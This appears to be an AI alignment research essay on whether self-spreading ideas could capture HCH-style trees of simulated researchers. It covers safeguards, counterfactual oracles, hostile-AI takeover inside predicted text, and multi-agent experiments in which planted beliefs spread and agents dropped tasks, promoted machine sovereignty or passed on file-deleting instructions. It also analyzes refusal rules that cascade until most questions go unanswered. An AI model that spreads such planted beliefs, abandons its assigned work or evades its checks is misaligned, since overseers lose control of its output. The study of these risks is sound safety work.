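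The two psychologists who proved the theorem and a colleague tested it on a simpler task with 288 students, arranged in lines of nine. Each student learned what height went with each width of bar, then took a test, and their answers became the next student's training material. The first student in each line learned a rule that wider bars go with greater heights, the opposite rule, a U-shaped rule or random pairings. Earlier research had found that people expect wider to go with taller, and within a few generations 28 of the 32 lines had settled on that rule. Only eight lines had started with it, so at least 20 of the other 24 switched to it. Three lines settled on the opposite rule, which suggests that the task had a second, smaller attractor.

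This is good evidence that real people can behave as the theorem predicts. But the students had only the bars they saw and their own expectations as reasons to prefer one rule to another. An answerer who studies malaria nets has many other facts to check a report against, so his chain should drift more slowly.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) used written messages, which are closer to the answers in HCH, in *Bad News Has Wings*. They had 154 people pass on information about nuclear energy or food additives in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles, containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements in total, and then wrote a message for the next person. The messages became more negative along the chains, though when the topics were considered separately, the trend was clear only for nuclear energy. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about food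 additives were negative. Participants who already knew more about a topic tended to pass on less negative messages.

An earlier experiment of this kind, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), also found that people amplify risks as they pass information on. Henry Brighton, one of the researchers, explained that people tend to pick out and pass on mainly what fits their preconceptions. According to PsyPost's *Risk perception social exchange can amplify subjective fears*, the original message can end up having a negligible effect on what the receiver thinks.

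Jagiello and Hills also tested something similar to restating the original question. They split each chain into two branches at the sixth person. In one branch, this person read the four original articles as well as the fifth person's message, and in the other, only the message. Participants who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But in the nuclear energy chains, both groups' messages were still more negative than those from the first position, and the two groups didn't differ significantly.

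With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone, but it suggests that going back to the source corrects a message's details more reliably than its slant. That would be a problem for HCH if Steiner is right that the likely attractors are framings and moods, because an answerer could restate the question and get every figure right while still working within the framing he inherited. There is also reason to expect HCH to do better, since these participants were writing short messages for a chance to win a £20 voucher, whereas Hugh has two weeks and can follow careful instructions.

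### When training rewards predictability

All of this would apply even to perfect simulations of Hugh. Steiner points out that training a model to imitate him could create self-sustaining patterns in another way. In iterated amplification, Hugh consults copies of the model before he writes his answer, so the model's own output helps determine the answer it has to predict.

Suppose Hugh reads a balanced reply about aid and institutions. He might draw any of several conclusions, and the model correctly predicts which one only 40% of the time. After an alarming reply, he nearly always writes the same warning, which the model predicts 95% of the time. If the developers reward accuracy across all the copies together, training will favour the alarming reply because it makes Hugh easier to predict. The prediction is *self-confirming* because the model's reply helps make it come true.

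Whether this happens depends on how the developers train the model. In ordinary imitation learning, the training procedure treats Hugh's answers as fixed data and doesn't reward the model for making them easier to predict. But the developers might train several versions and keep the most accurate one, or use a method that rewards an output for its later effects. Either choice could favour models that make people predictable. Steiner thinks developers can avoid this problem with enough foresight.

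He connects it to the equation for HCH, which can have several solutions. A finite tree mostly avoids this ambiguity, but training can bring it back. Each round of training in effect produces a table that lists a reply to every possible message, and a person who can consult one table produces the next. If he always gives the same reply to the same message and table, and messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many tables, so the process must eventually settle on one table or cycle through several. A Hugh who always contradicted his copies would alternate between yes and no forever. Training on a mixture of earlier rounds might smooth this out, but it could also preserve a mood or framing that all those rounds shared.

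AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong developed the counterfactual oracle to deal with self-confirming predictions. The oracle earns a score only for outputs that nobody reads. Christiano seems to have arrived at the same basic idea independently. In HCH, Hugh would answer a random selection of questions without seeing the model's predictions.

If Hugh uses copies of the model as assistants while he writes his own answer, their replies affect what he writes, so the model still influences the answer it has to predict, even when its prediction is hidden from him. To rule this out, the developers would need real people as his assistants, and as his assistants' assistants. Steiner expects that removing this influence might require expensive training data, with real humans in a large share of the roles. Even if Hugh worked without assistants and spent two weeks on each question, checking one question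 in a thousand would take about 38 years of human work for every million questions.

Scoring the hidden predictions is also difficult, because the program that does it must be simple enough to have no security holes that the model's output could exploit, yet able to tell whether two long answers amount to the same thing. One participant in the forum discussion of the household scheme suspected that a lot would depend on how the developers defined this similarity, which he thought was complicated even in theory.

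A counterfactual oracle would also reproduce any attractors in Hugh's own thinking. Steiner thinks tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might detect a model that explicitly chose outputs for their ability to spread. But they might not help against a model that reached the same attractors by imitating human reasoning well.

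## The view that dangerous ideas are rare and can be screened out

Steiner expects harmful patterns wherever people think, but other researchers see harmful ideas as rare among the enormous number of possible texts. If they are right, developers can steer HCH away from most of these ideas and catch the rest. David Udell, who studied the question during a philosophy PhD, worked this view out in some detail. He is mainly concerned with *adversarial questions*, which change a researcher's goals so much that he stops answering in good faith and may start to deceive the people above him or try to convert them. Udell thinks the problem is real but tractable.

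Part of Udell's confidence comes from Christiano's intuition, as he understands it, that a larger tree should be safer. A larger tree explores more questions, so it runs into more harmful texts by chance. But it also has more computing power to spend on safeguards, and safeguards designed for the purpose should use that power more efficiently than chance does. This is an informed guess about how two trends compare, and nobody has measured either one.

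The argument holds only if nothing inside or outside the tree is trying to produce harmful texts, and answerers seldom come across them by chance. The safeguards must also catch most of the harmful texts that do appear, and must not all miss the same ones. Finally, a model trained to imitate Hugh must follow the safeguards as well as he does.

### Can safeguards keep up with a growing tree?

Christiano's 2019 essay "Universality and consequentialism within HCH" takes up the problem without assuming that the danger is small. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, selection among the ideas of 10^100 humans should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced our species. Christiano's remedy is to have HCH screen its own work and withhold any answer it judges harmful.

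Shah gives a rough estimate of what this could achieve. If a piece of work turns malicious with probability ε, whatever the question, then a check that takes k times as much work goes wrong with probability about kε. If three checks vote, a malicious answer gets through with probability roughly k²ε². With ε at one in a million and k at 10, this probability is one in ten billion. The checks have to take fairly little work, however, because with k at 1,000 the probability is one in a million again.

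A second calculation, with invented figures, shows how checks could keep pace with a growing tree. Suppose one answerer in a million meets a harmful text, and each check independently misses a tenth of these texts. In the charity example, about 11,000 of the eleven billion answerers would meet one. With six checks on every answer, the expected number of undetected texts would be 0.011. A tree ten times as large would need only a seventh check to match that number, and an eighth would make it safer than the smaller tree. This is the strongest reason to believe Christiano's intuition, since each extra check cuts the number of misses tenfold but adds only modestly to the work.

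Screening stops working if the checks all miss the same harmful texts. Suppose one harmful text in a hundred gets past every check because the checkers are all copies of Hugh. About 110 texts would get through in the smaller tree and 1,100 in the larger one, however many checks the developers added. Shah's estimate has the same limit, because it assumes that failures don't depend on the input. He says that inputs very likely to cause failure are the harder case, and that he particularly doesn't understand how the essay deals with them.

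As far as Shah can tell, Christiano hopes that a well-informed checker can detect any malicious process. If a scheme among the answerers is going to break HCH, the reason it could work must be somewhere in their thinking, and a checker who knows everything they know will find that reason too. A system has this property, which Christiano calls *universality*, if we would trust its beliefs over those of any process it examines.

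This could expose a plot, but it is less clear what it would expose in the warning about aid and institutions, which has no hidden plan behind it. The Alignment Newsletter also points out that the definition of universality doesn't rule out arguments that convince people for the wrong reasons.

Calling these encounters accidents is also problematic. Udell himself contrasts someone who picks library books at random with someone whose books are recommended by a person who wants to convert him. The second reader is much more likely to convert after reading the same number of books. Selection among messages, as Wentworth described it, falls between these two cases because it favours persuasive messages even if nobody intends to convert anyone.

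### Ideologies, threats and strange strings

Udell describes three classes of dangerous input, which differ a lot in how likely Hugh is to meet them and to give in.

Ideological arguments come first because they have worked before. The most influential ideologies of the last century got people to abandon their earlier goals, recruit others and hold back competing ideas. They are therefore self-propagating in the full sense, and of Udell's examples they come closest to what capture requires. Hugh will almost certainly encounter some, since any good library has the manifestos. Udell doubts that he would yield, because the developers can choose someone who isn't easily taken in, warn him about attempts to change his values, and record him only when he is thinking as he does during serious research. The model would then learn that style of thinking rather than the one he uses when arguing about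 politics.

That seems right for manifestos that already exist, and developers could test Hugh on them beforehand. The view is less reassuring about arguments that the tree itself produces. Hugh is a careful man, and billions of copies of him will tend to write in terms he finds convincing, about things he already cares about. The warning about institutions, for example, wouldn't strike him as ideology.

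The next class is credible threats. In Udell's example, an answerer uses a powerful theorem prover to look for unforeseen consequences of his models of the world. It returns a valid proof that unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him up to this moment and then torture them forever. He checks the proof and finds no mistake. Udell expects even a level-headed, forewarned researcher to comply unless he is extraordinarily brave.

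So an answerer who met such a threat might be very likely to yield, but meeting one seems unlikely. Nobody has yet found a convincing one, which suggests that they are at least uncommon among the ideas people have explored. Udell replies that the problem exists if even one possible question contains such a threat. That is true, but the threat would do harm only if an answerer met that question.

The proof is also weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the threat follows from certain assumptions about the world, which Hugh can reject. He could also adopt a firm policy of ignoring all such threats, which would give anyone much less reason to make them. But he can't dismiss simulated copies of himself as far-fetched, because he consults them all day. If he gives in, he might spread the threat by warning his reader, or keep it to himself to spare his reader the proof.

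Udell's last class is much broader. Nearly all possible messages of up to 280 characters are nonsense, and most of the ideas in the rest have never occurred to anyone. Udell suspects that some short strings, perhaps meaningless ones, could change a person's goals outright, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. He reasons that the brain didn't evolve to be secure, and that people have read only a tiny fraction of what they could.

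If such strings exist, a warning probably won't help Hugh, because they don't work by persuading him. But he is protected because he will never find one by luck. There are about 10^400 strings of 280 lower-case letters and spaces. If one string in 10^100 were dangerous, and every answerer in the charity tree read a million strings at random, the chance that anybody read a dangerous one would be about one in 10^84.

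A deliberate search, in which a program scores candidates and keeps improving the best ones, can reach strings that random sampling never would. If the score depends at all on how a string affects the reader, the search may find dangerous strings that nobody asked for. Udell is therefore most worried about *unrestricted searches over computations*, in which an answerer has a computer try programs of every kind until one fits his purpose. He thinks such a search is likely to turn up a program with goals of its own, which could then produce attacks on purpose. The argument that safeguards outpace accidents would then no longer apply, because the harmful texts would not be accidents.

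### A rulebook for Hugh

Udell's main defence is to give Hugh rules before the developers record his work. One rule forbids him to run unrestricted searches. Others could tell him to reply that he can't answer safely when a question is about politics or decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. The threats are most likely to come up in questions about decision theory. Udell would combine these rules with limits on message length and inspection of other answerers' work.

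Udell thinks the developers can write the rules without foreseeing every danger, because they can rule out whole regions of questions and accept that many harmless ones will go unanswered. He also assumes that ordinary human thinking is a poor way of finding attacks. People have thought for a long time and produced few texts that turn a careful reader against his own goals. We have no such record for other kinds of search, so Hugh should search only in the ways humans do.

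How far this record applies depends on the size of the tree. The tree in the charity example does about 400 million years of thinking, and the world's population lives through that many years in less than three weeks. If human thought rarely produces attacks in that amount of time, the tree probably won't either. With twenty levels, however, the tree would do around a million times as much thinking as everyone who has ever lived, assuming 100 billion people with an average life of thirty years. We can infer little from history about what a tree that size would produce. The record is also much more reassuring about attacks than about self-propagating ideas, which people have produced in abundance.

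Refusing questions also has drawbacks. The charity question leads quickly to politics, since aid can strengthen good governments and prop up bad ones. A ban on political questions would stop the warning about institutions, but it would also keep the top answerer from learning of any real effect aid has on institutions.

Refusals can also spread. Suppose one bottom-level question in a thousand gets a refusal, and every reader refuses if any of the ten replies he receives is a refusal. The share of refusals would be about 1% one level up, 10% at the second level, 63% at the third and nearly 100% at the fourth. The rulebook would have to tell answerers how to continue when a reply is missing and how to say clearly what is missing.

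One commenter on Udell's paper asked whether refusal means giving up on moral and political progress, which may need to keep pace with technology. Udell accepted that it does for now. He thinks people reason hopelessly badly about politics, and would use HCH only for the research needed to build a second, better-designed AI system that could help with politics later. The plan is coherent if alignment research doesn't require contested judgements about values, but the charity question suggests that even fairly practical problems sometimes require them.

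Udell was less comfortable about decision theory. The same commenter pointed out that competitors and potential partners may confront people with decision-theoretic problems whether or not HCH discusses them. Udell added that researchers will plausibly need a lot of decision theory to finish alignment work, so a complete ban could defeat the purpose of the system. He hopes that answerers can work on it while avoiding its most dangerous parts, as he thinks some careful people already do. He called his own reply inadequate and said the problem would need its own project.

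Safeguards would also give an advantage to rivals with faster, less cautious systems. Having copies inspect other copies' work roughly doubles the computation needed for each question, and tighter limits on messages require a larger tree for the same amount of thought. If safety depends on careful developers staying ahead, safeguards that slow them down also reduce safety to some extent. Udell concludes that the modified HCH would be much less competitive than other systems, and that its designers can't simply expect people to use it instead.

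### Messages planted from outside

Banning dangerous searches inside HCH doesn't stop outsiders from running them. The commenter who asked about politics also described an attack in which an AI system with other goals searches for an innocent-looking message that, when HCH processes it, leads one answerer to write an adversarial question for another. This could happen even if every answerer obeyed the rulebook, and screening incoming text might not catch the message.

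Udell replied that he had been imagining a world without AI-assisted adversaries who have access to HCH. He expected his defences to hold against what HCH might run into in its own research, but not against such adversaries. This is a large concession, because an adversary doesn't need direct access if answerers read documents from the outside world. Udell pictures HCH as a building with one researcher, a well-stocked library and no internet connection. That would keep out planted messages if the library were older than any system able to write them. But HCH is supposed to do alignment research, and the most useful papers for that are recent.

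### Whether a trained model would keep the rules

Even if Hugh never breaks a rule, a model trained on his answers might, because machine-learning systems can learn the wrong pattern from good examples. Udell illustrates this with a model that looks for bone tumours in X-rays. If all its training images come from one hospital's machine, it may rely on a subtle feature of their colouring and then fail on images from another hospital. Similarly, a model might learn to refuse questions that contain political words and miss a political argument made in the language of statistics.

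Another commenter doubted that training examples could settle the matter. Eventually a case will come up in which the reasons for breaking a rule are stronger than any in the training data. Some models would stick to the rule and others wouldn't, but both kinds would fit the training data. It also isn't obvious which is better, since a sensible person would sometimes overrule any fixed set of rules. Udell agreed that such cases are hard. He had come to think that iterated amplification assumes there is a way to ensure that training has given a model the intended goals, such as very powerful tools for inspecting it, and that assumption worried him.

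The same commenter had a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect copy of Hugh. Suppose someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and Hugh knows that the world will be saved if he answers "42" and destroyed if he answers anything else. He will answer "42", because he cares about people. So choosing a man with good values doesn't guarantee that he will answer the question he was asked. If a rule forbids that answer, he will look for a permitted way to get the message out.

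The example is contrived, but anyone who sincerely believes in an urgent self-propagating idea is in a similar position, except that they may be wrong. If they think a rule is doing harm, good character gives them more reason to get around it.

Udell answered that a meek research assistant would be enough for a first system, even if it worked dutifully on badly chosen questions. The commenter had no objection to such an assistant but saw no argument that this method would produce one. HCH is supposed to be safe because it imitates a human, and a meek HCH would sometimes have to depart from what the human would do. Udell accepted a related suggestion, that in practice a research group with tools and bylaws would take Hugh's place, and thought such a group might be more robust to dangerous ideas.

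Steiner also commented, and convinced Udell that attractors model these dangers better than adversarial examples, which the paper had relied on. Udell now expected adversarial examples to matter less as long as HCH creates no adversaries of its own.

That weakens his case for the rulebook. A ban on unrestricted searches keeps Hugh within ordinary human thinking, where Steiner expects to find the attractors. Extra computing power might still help, but only if Hugh's copies can recognise a mood or a framing as a problem while they share it.

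## The view that the risk is no worse than in ordinary human thinking

Real researchers also share moods and framings without noticing them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, used this fact to defend imitation in a comment on Steiner's post. She argued that if people could plausibly solve the alignment problem themselves, then a sufficiently reliable imitation of them, given enough copies and time, would find the same solution. If the imitation is bound to end up in some strange attractor, then so is the research it imitates, and leaving the problem to human researchers would not reduce the risk of capture.

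Even if the risk is no worse than in ordinary human thinking, that doesn't show that imitation is safe. If a human field has a 30% chance of settling on a wrong theory, a faithful imitation of it has about the same chance and gets there sooner. The speed may even increase the risk. Over thirty years, new events can correct a human field that has gone wrong, but simulated researchers who do the same work in an afternoon have only the information they started with.

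Wentworth accepts a version of the argument. He writes that simulated researchers would do no worse than real ones if they had a stable place to work for a long time. But he objects that HCH, a tree of short-lived copies, is very different from a person with a long career. Shah, who is more hopeful, also treats the comparison with one person thinking for a very long time as mostly an aid to intuition. He thinks it would be enough for safety if a large team of non-experts could match an expert.

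### One mind, short letters and an expected answer

Steiner agreed that a person's ordinary life can be seen as a process with attractors. But he thought HCH differs in three ways: it copies one psychology throughout, its messages are tiny compared with what a person carries over from one day to the next, and each copy has to produce an answer.

A researcher who finds an argument irresistible usually has colleagues who find it silly, but every reader in HCH is a copy of Hugh. Steiner expects this to make attractors stranger and longer-lasting, and to let them draw in more kinds of message. Kosoy replied that developers could imitate many people, perhaps the whole community of AI safety researchers, communicating through a fixed channel such as a forum. That community has blind spots too, since its members read much the same things, but real research would suffer from them as well. Her proposal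 therefore brings the risk back to the level of ordinary research, though perhaps not much below it.

The narrow messages are harder to deal with, because a fresh copy inherits only a few pages, whereas tomorrow's Hugh inherits today's half-formed doubts, including the feeling that some step wasn't quite right. Kosoy suggests longer working periods. Even with two weeks, a copy could spend one week learning the earlier results and the other improving on them, so a million periods would produce about 19,000 years of new work. With eight-week periods, the week of reading would take up only an eighth of the time.

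She admits that learning from text has drawbacks and that some intuitions are hard to write down. The record would also keep growing, and nobody can absorb a thousand years of notes in a week, so later copies would depend on summaries. Summaries tend to keep conclusions and leave out the unease that came with them. This gives confidently stated ideas an advantage they wouldn't have in one person's memory.

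Kosoy's good reply to the point about answers is that the participants decide what counts as an answer. Hugh could ask for the most useful thoughts about alignment he can come up with in N rounds. If N is 1, he thinks for his allotted time and writes down what he has. If N is larger, he asks a copy the same question with N − 1 rounds, studies the reply and improves it. The result can be a notebook full of open questions, so nobody has to force a conclusion.

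In this arrangement the copies form a line rather than a wide tree. Since each copy reads only one document, an idea can't take over by appearing in several replies at once. Suppose the idea occurs to one copy in a million, and each later copy keeps it with 99% probability. In the long run, only about one notebook in ten thousand will contain it. But if no copy ever drops the idea, the notebook has about a 63% chance of containing it after a million rounds. The line also resembles the chains that Griffiths and Kalish analysed, whose later members came to reflect their own starting assumptions.

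One person who thought for 19,000 years would have the same problem, so in that sense the parity argument holds. A real research field is a more useful comparison. A thousand researchers also do about 20,000 years of work in two decades, but they think differently from one another and can run experiments.

Steiner thinks all three problems have fairly obvious solutions if developers can imitate people directly, but are harder to solve in iterated amplification. Kosoy would rather not split questions up at all. In her preferred scheme, the model consults the real person whenever its data support several incompatible predictions of what he would do, and it needs to do so less often over time. She has shown how this works in a theoretical model that nobody could yet implement. She also concedes that reliable imitation might be harder than aiming at human values directly, since an imitator has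 no way to identify which features of a person matter.

### Hostile AI in the imitated world

Kosoy herself sees another reason why the risk might be worse than in ordinary human thinking. A model that predicts what a person will write must also predict what will happen to him. If a hostile AI might take over while he is working, some of the predicted text will be text that this AI wrote or influenced.

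Wentworth imagines asking a language model for one of his own posts from 2050. If the model predicts poorly, the post will be useless. If it predicts well, and predicts that AI will have taken over by then, it may produce what a vastly more capable AI would write while pretending to be him. Such a post would presumably be written to influence readers in ways that help the takeover happen. A perfect simulation of Hugh in a closed room would avoid this, but putting a date in a prompt doesn't create a closed room, because the model still predicts what someone is likely to write in the real world.

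The risk depends on where the extra thinking time comes from. If a model predicts Hugh's views after twenty years of work, a takeover at any point in those years could affect its output. Kosoy's notebook scheme is safer because it repeats the same short period, like "groundhog day", and carries over only the notes. The chance of a takeover in each round then depends on present conditions rather than on those of a more dangerous future.

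Repetition can still raise the total risk. If a hostile AI has a 0.1% chance of a successful attack in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand rounds is about 63%. (Kosoy's own note gives 37%, which is the chance that no attack succeeds.) But if the model has enough information about the world to determine whether an attack will succeed in the period it keeps repeating, the outcome is the same in every round and the total risk stays at 0.1%. More information about the outside world could therefore make this scheme safer, whereas Udell's closed library is meant to keep the outside world away from the answerers.

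Kosoy at first thought a hierarchy of copies would be the safest arrangement, since everyone in it works over the same short period. She later withdrew this claim because the model might give each copy a separate outside world. In the charity tree, if the chance of a hostile AI taking over in any two weeks were one in a billion, about eleven of the eleven billion answerers would be writing from a world where this had just happened. A capable adversary could design these answerers' replies to be passed on, and Udell didn't expect his defences to hold against such replies.

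This differs from human research, where researchers live through each fortnight only once. Kosoy also expects the risk of takeover to be much higher by the time anyone can build such a system than when she wrote.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 proposal for an AI that learns to imitate one person, identifies shielding the model from the outside world as its biggest obstacle. The model would learn from the person in a very carefully constructed environment, so that it never had to predict anything beyond him. Data from his brain would make his actions much easier to predict. The proposal leaves open how hard it would be to build such an environment.

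Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they try to rebut six arguments to the contrary. The 2025 proposal is less optimistic about large neural networks, because predicting a person can take more intelligence than being that person, so training might produce a clever predictor that stops behaving like that person in new situations. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, ideas could still capture the hierarchy, because an imitator that threatens nobody could perfectly reproduce a despairing mood or a bad framing.

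### Arguments that survive every review

If no hostile AI is involved, and faithful copies of Hugh examine an idea very carefully and still accept it, it is unclear why this should count as capture.

Christiano discussed this problem in 2016 in terms of "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which convince people without giving them good reason to be convinced. He hoped that meta-execution, in which no answerer sees the whole input, would weaken such arguments. An answerer might see only that x follows from a and b, where each letter stands for a claim he doesn't read. He would then judge the argument's structure without seeing its rhetoric.

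Suppose an argument convinces Hugh. He then reviews an abstract record of how he evaluated it and decides he was right to be convinced. He reviews the record of that review, reaches the same verdict, and so on without end. If a bad argument could pass all these reviews, security amplification would have a limit, because an attacker who found that argument would succeed however many rounds of amplification the developers added.

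Christiano grants that a plainly wrong argument of this kind is conceivable but finds it very hard to construct a plausible example. He thinks that an argument's continuing to pass is fairly strong evidence that it convinces Hugh for reasons he would endorse. He thinks a much more likely failure is that people won't manage to judge arguments in this abstract way and will have to read them whole. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

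However, reviewers who share a flaw can miss the errors it causes. Suppose one charity in a hundred is fraudulent, and a screening method flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 10% of the honest ones. Hugh learns that the method has flagged a charity and concludes that it is 90% likely to be fraudulent. The correct figure is about 8%, because out of a thousand charities the method flags nine fraudulent ones and 99 honest ones. If Hugh has never learned to allow for how rare fraud is, the record of his reasoning will look fine to him. The record of the review will also look fine to him, because each reviewer applies the same faulty rule.

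Christiano could answer that he cares about what Hugh would think if Hugh fully understood how he had evaluated the argument. Hugh would change his mind if he saw the thousand charities counted out. This answer saves the principle, but a real tree contains only the reviews that someone thinks to run. If no one thinks to count the actual frauds, a hundred more reviews of the same kind won't help.

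The fraud estimate is also a shared error rather than capture, because it doesn't make its readers spread it. The warning about aid and institutions does make its readers spread it, and it too could pass every review if each reviewer considers it prudent. The usual test for capture still applies. If the warning would dominate the final report even when the evidence is altered so that aid has no effect on institutions, then it has captured the hierarchy, even if Hugh approves it at every level.

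### Which deliberation counts

That test requires changing the facts that would settle a question, and some questions, such as the moral weight of future people, have no such facts. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. If we defined Hugh's considered view as HCH's output, its final answer to a moral question would automatically be correct, and capture would be impossible. To say that an idea has captured the tree, we have to compare the tree's answer with what Hugh would conclude by some other process.

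The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. This view had been something like his best guess about the nature of ethics, but he is troubled by problems of circularity, indeterminacy and what he calls passivity.

Hugh's case shows how the first two could arise. He might reach one view of future people after ten years alone, another after ten years with hostile critics, and a third in a tree of copies. He could ask his idealised self which process to trust, but he would first have to decide which idealised self to ask. This wouldn't matter if all reasonable processes led to the same view, but nobody knows whether they do.

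Carlsmith concludes that without strong empirical assumptions, idealisation can't provide the single authoritative standard that some people hope for. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to different processes and hypothetical selves. But they can't defer forever to the person they would become, and have to decide some things themselves, often now.

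Hugh therefore has to make some of the decision before the tree runs. He could say in advance that he would distrust any view he reached through threats, exhaustion, or the repetition of a frightening remark. If his copies later reach a view in one of those ways, their approval shouldn't count for much, because the idea has influenced the people judging it. But the earlier Hugh isn't a perfect judge either, since people who change their minds for good moral reasons often end up with views that would have alarmed them before.

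### Plain incompetence

In his reply to Steiner, Wentworth wrote that people's ordinary incompetence is probably a more important problem for HCH than malign ideas. The system could do all sorts of things if Hugh divided problems perfectly, knew exactly what to ask and made sure some copy handled everything important. Wentworth doubts that real people can do this, whatever their values.

Steiner also takes this danger seriously. In his worst case, people ask HCH to design a safe AI and get back one that pursues something worthless, such as making data as compressible as possible. This could happen without any idea spreading, if the answerers misunderstood the problem.

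Some tasks divide well. One defender of HCH gave the example of choosing where to buy a house, with hundreds of cities to consider and dozens of neighbourhoods in each. One copy checks safety in one neighbourhood, another checks prices there, and a third combines their reports. Other copies then compare neighbourhoods in pairs and keep the better of each, which would narrow 6,000 neighbourhoods to one in thirteen rounds.

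The method fails if the features depend on one another. Suppose a good school is only useful to Hugh if his journey to work is short enough for him to take his children there. The copy who studies schools never hears about the journey, so the combined score is wrong, even though every report is accurate and nobody has tried to persuade anyone. The design of a safe AI may consist largely of dependencies like this.

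Developers could try to tell incompetence from capture by asking the tree unrelated questions. An incompetent tree will probably make different mistakes about malaria nets, housing and mathematics, while a captured one may keep returning to the same warning or gloomy tone. Developers could also remove the suspicious passages from the replies and have the top answerer start again. This wouldn't help him find a connection he had missed between schools and journeys, but it might free him from the influence of the warning about institutions.

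Steiner suggests trying HCH on easier problems first. This is a good way to detect incompetence, because answers should get worse as problems become harder to divide. It is a weaker test for capture, because an idea may need many levels to spread, so a deeper tree could be captured even if a shallow one passed every test.

The two failures can also occur together. Someone who can't see how ten replies about a difficult problem fit together will be tempted to rely on whichever reply includes a claim about what really matters, such as the warning about institutions. Better methods for dividing and combining work might therefore reduce both risks, even if Wentworth is right about which is larger.

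## How ideas spread in experiments with groups of language models

Nobody has built a tree of simulated Hughs, but researchers have put groups of AI agents together and recorded what they pass on. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, for instance to edit files or message other agents. These groups are the nearest available test of how capture might happen. The agents are often copies of one model and influence one another only through text. Some experiments also wipe an agent's memory between meetings, so it starts each one much like a new copy of Hugh. Anyone who ran iterated amplification today would probably use language models as the assistants, so the experiments closely resemble that scheme.

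These experiments are a worse guide to how Hugh would behave. He has two weeks for a question, while most of the agents had a few dozen turns at most. Developers train language models to follow instructions, which may make them more gullible than a careful man. But developers also train the models to refuse manipulative instructions, and Hugh has had no such training. In most of the experiments, the researchers also planted the idea, so the results can show how well an idea spreads once it exists, but not how often one would arise.

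### A belief planted among six coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In the first set-up, six agents had 30 turns each. Five worked on a shared software project. They took coding tasks from a queue, and could edit files, run commands and message one another. The sixth could only send messages, and its job was to spread a belief that the researchers had put in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first.

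The beliefs were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers used a language model to produce variants of the prompts, tried each variant on a group of agents, and used the ones that spread best as the starting point for the next generation. They usually ran this process for nine generations. The results therefore apply to unusually catchy versions of each belief.

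Each of the five coding agents kept a private memory file and had one last turn to record what mattered to it before everything else disappeared. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. A file that only repeated a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, the agent had to take up the cause independently, for example by proposing its own conservation measures. This test is stricter than the one in the spread model, where any answer containing the idea counted as infected.

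Whether a belief spread depended heavily on its content and on the model. The belief in AI supremacy spread to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not to any running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The benign beliefs spread much more widely. DeepSeek appeared to resist the one about AI welfare, but this seems to be because it wrote nothing in its memory file.

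Adoption also depended on the layout of the network. In the first layout, the infected agent could message all the others. In the second, it could message only one agent, which could then talk to the rest. Adoption was low in the second layout because the belief usually didn't spread beyond that one agent, although it sometimes did. The researchers had bred the prompts in the first layout, where the belief didn't need to be passed on again, so the low adoption partly reflects what they selected for.

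Some of the groups abandoned their work. In one run, agents assigned to write ordinary software started a project to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. In another, agents running Gemini 3 Flash dropped their tasks, wrote slogans about machine sovereignty into shared files and discussed how to deal with agents that hadn't joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but these two runs do show capture, because the groups' output had little to do with their assigned tasks by then.

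### A chain of agents with wiped memories

The second set-up in *Mind Viruses* is closer to HCH because the idea has to pass through a chain of agents, as it would to reach the top of a tree. An agent carrying the idea met a newcomer without it, and each had ten turns. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the agents' files. One file described the agent's character and goals. The system added this file to the agent's prompt each time the agent started running, and the agent could rewrite it. If the newcomer's files now contained the idea and enough encouragement to spread it, the newcomer went on to meet a fresh agent. The researchers ran many meetings at each step to measure the infection rate for every link in the chain.

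Over ten steps, many of the ideologies kept spreading while losing their original content. An argument for AI supremacy turned into a promise to maintain a set of rules until humans had decided what they wanted. An argument for American dominance turned into remarks about how important the agents' software was. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that infection rates didn't fall as the ideology faded.

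Steiner's attractors should behave like this, with messages that all differ but stay within a family. The ideas also drifted toward what the agents found more acceptable, as agents reworded them and blended them with the default description of a helpful assistant in their own files. Chains of iterated learning similarly end up at the learners' own assumptions. This drift is reassuring about harmful ideologies, but even a harmless ritual can crowd out the answer when a tree has to answer a question about malaria nets.

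Other prompts avoided the drift by including a request for each reader to copy them word for word. This weakens Steiner's argument that a message that works only in one exact form won't last. A language model can easily copy a page exactly, and so can Hugh if his computer lets him paste text into his answer.

The researchers also bred prompts that asked for an action, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. These prompts spread well, and the table shows the results when infected agents met uninfected ones.

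| Where the infected agent carried the idea | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent's character file, written by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent's character file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Some other file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The large difference between the last two rows comes mostly from how often carriers brought the idea up again. Agents that had stored it outside the character file usually never did. When a carrier did bring it up, the next agent adopted it 62%, 71% and 55% of the time in the three cases, so carriers varied much less in how well they persuaded others than in how well they remembered the idea. Only 12% of the later carriers had stored the idea outside the character file.

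Like the agents in the upper rows, Hugh keeps his memory between reading his replies and writing his answer. He could still drop an idea because he is busy with something else.

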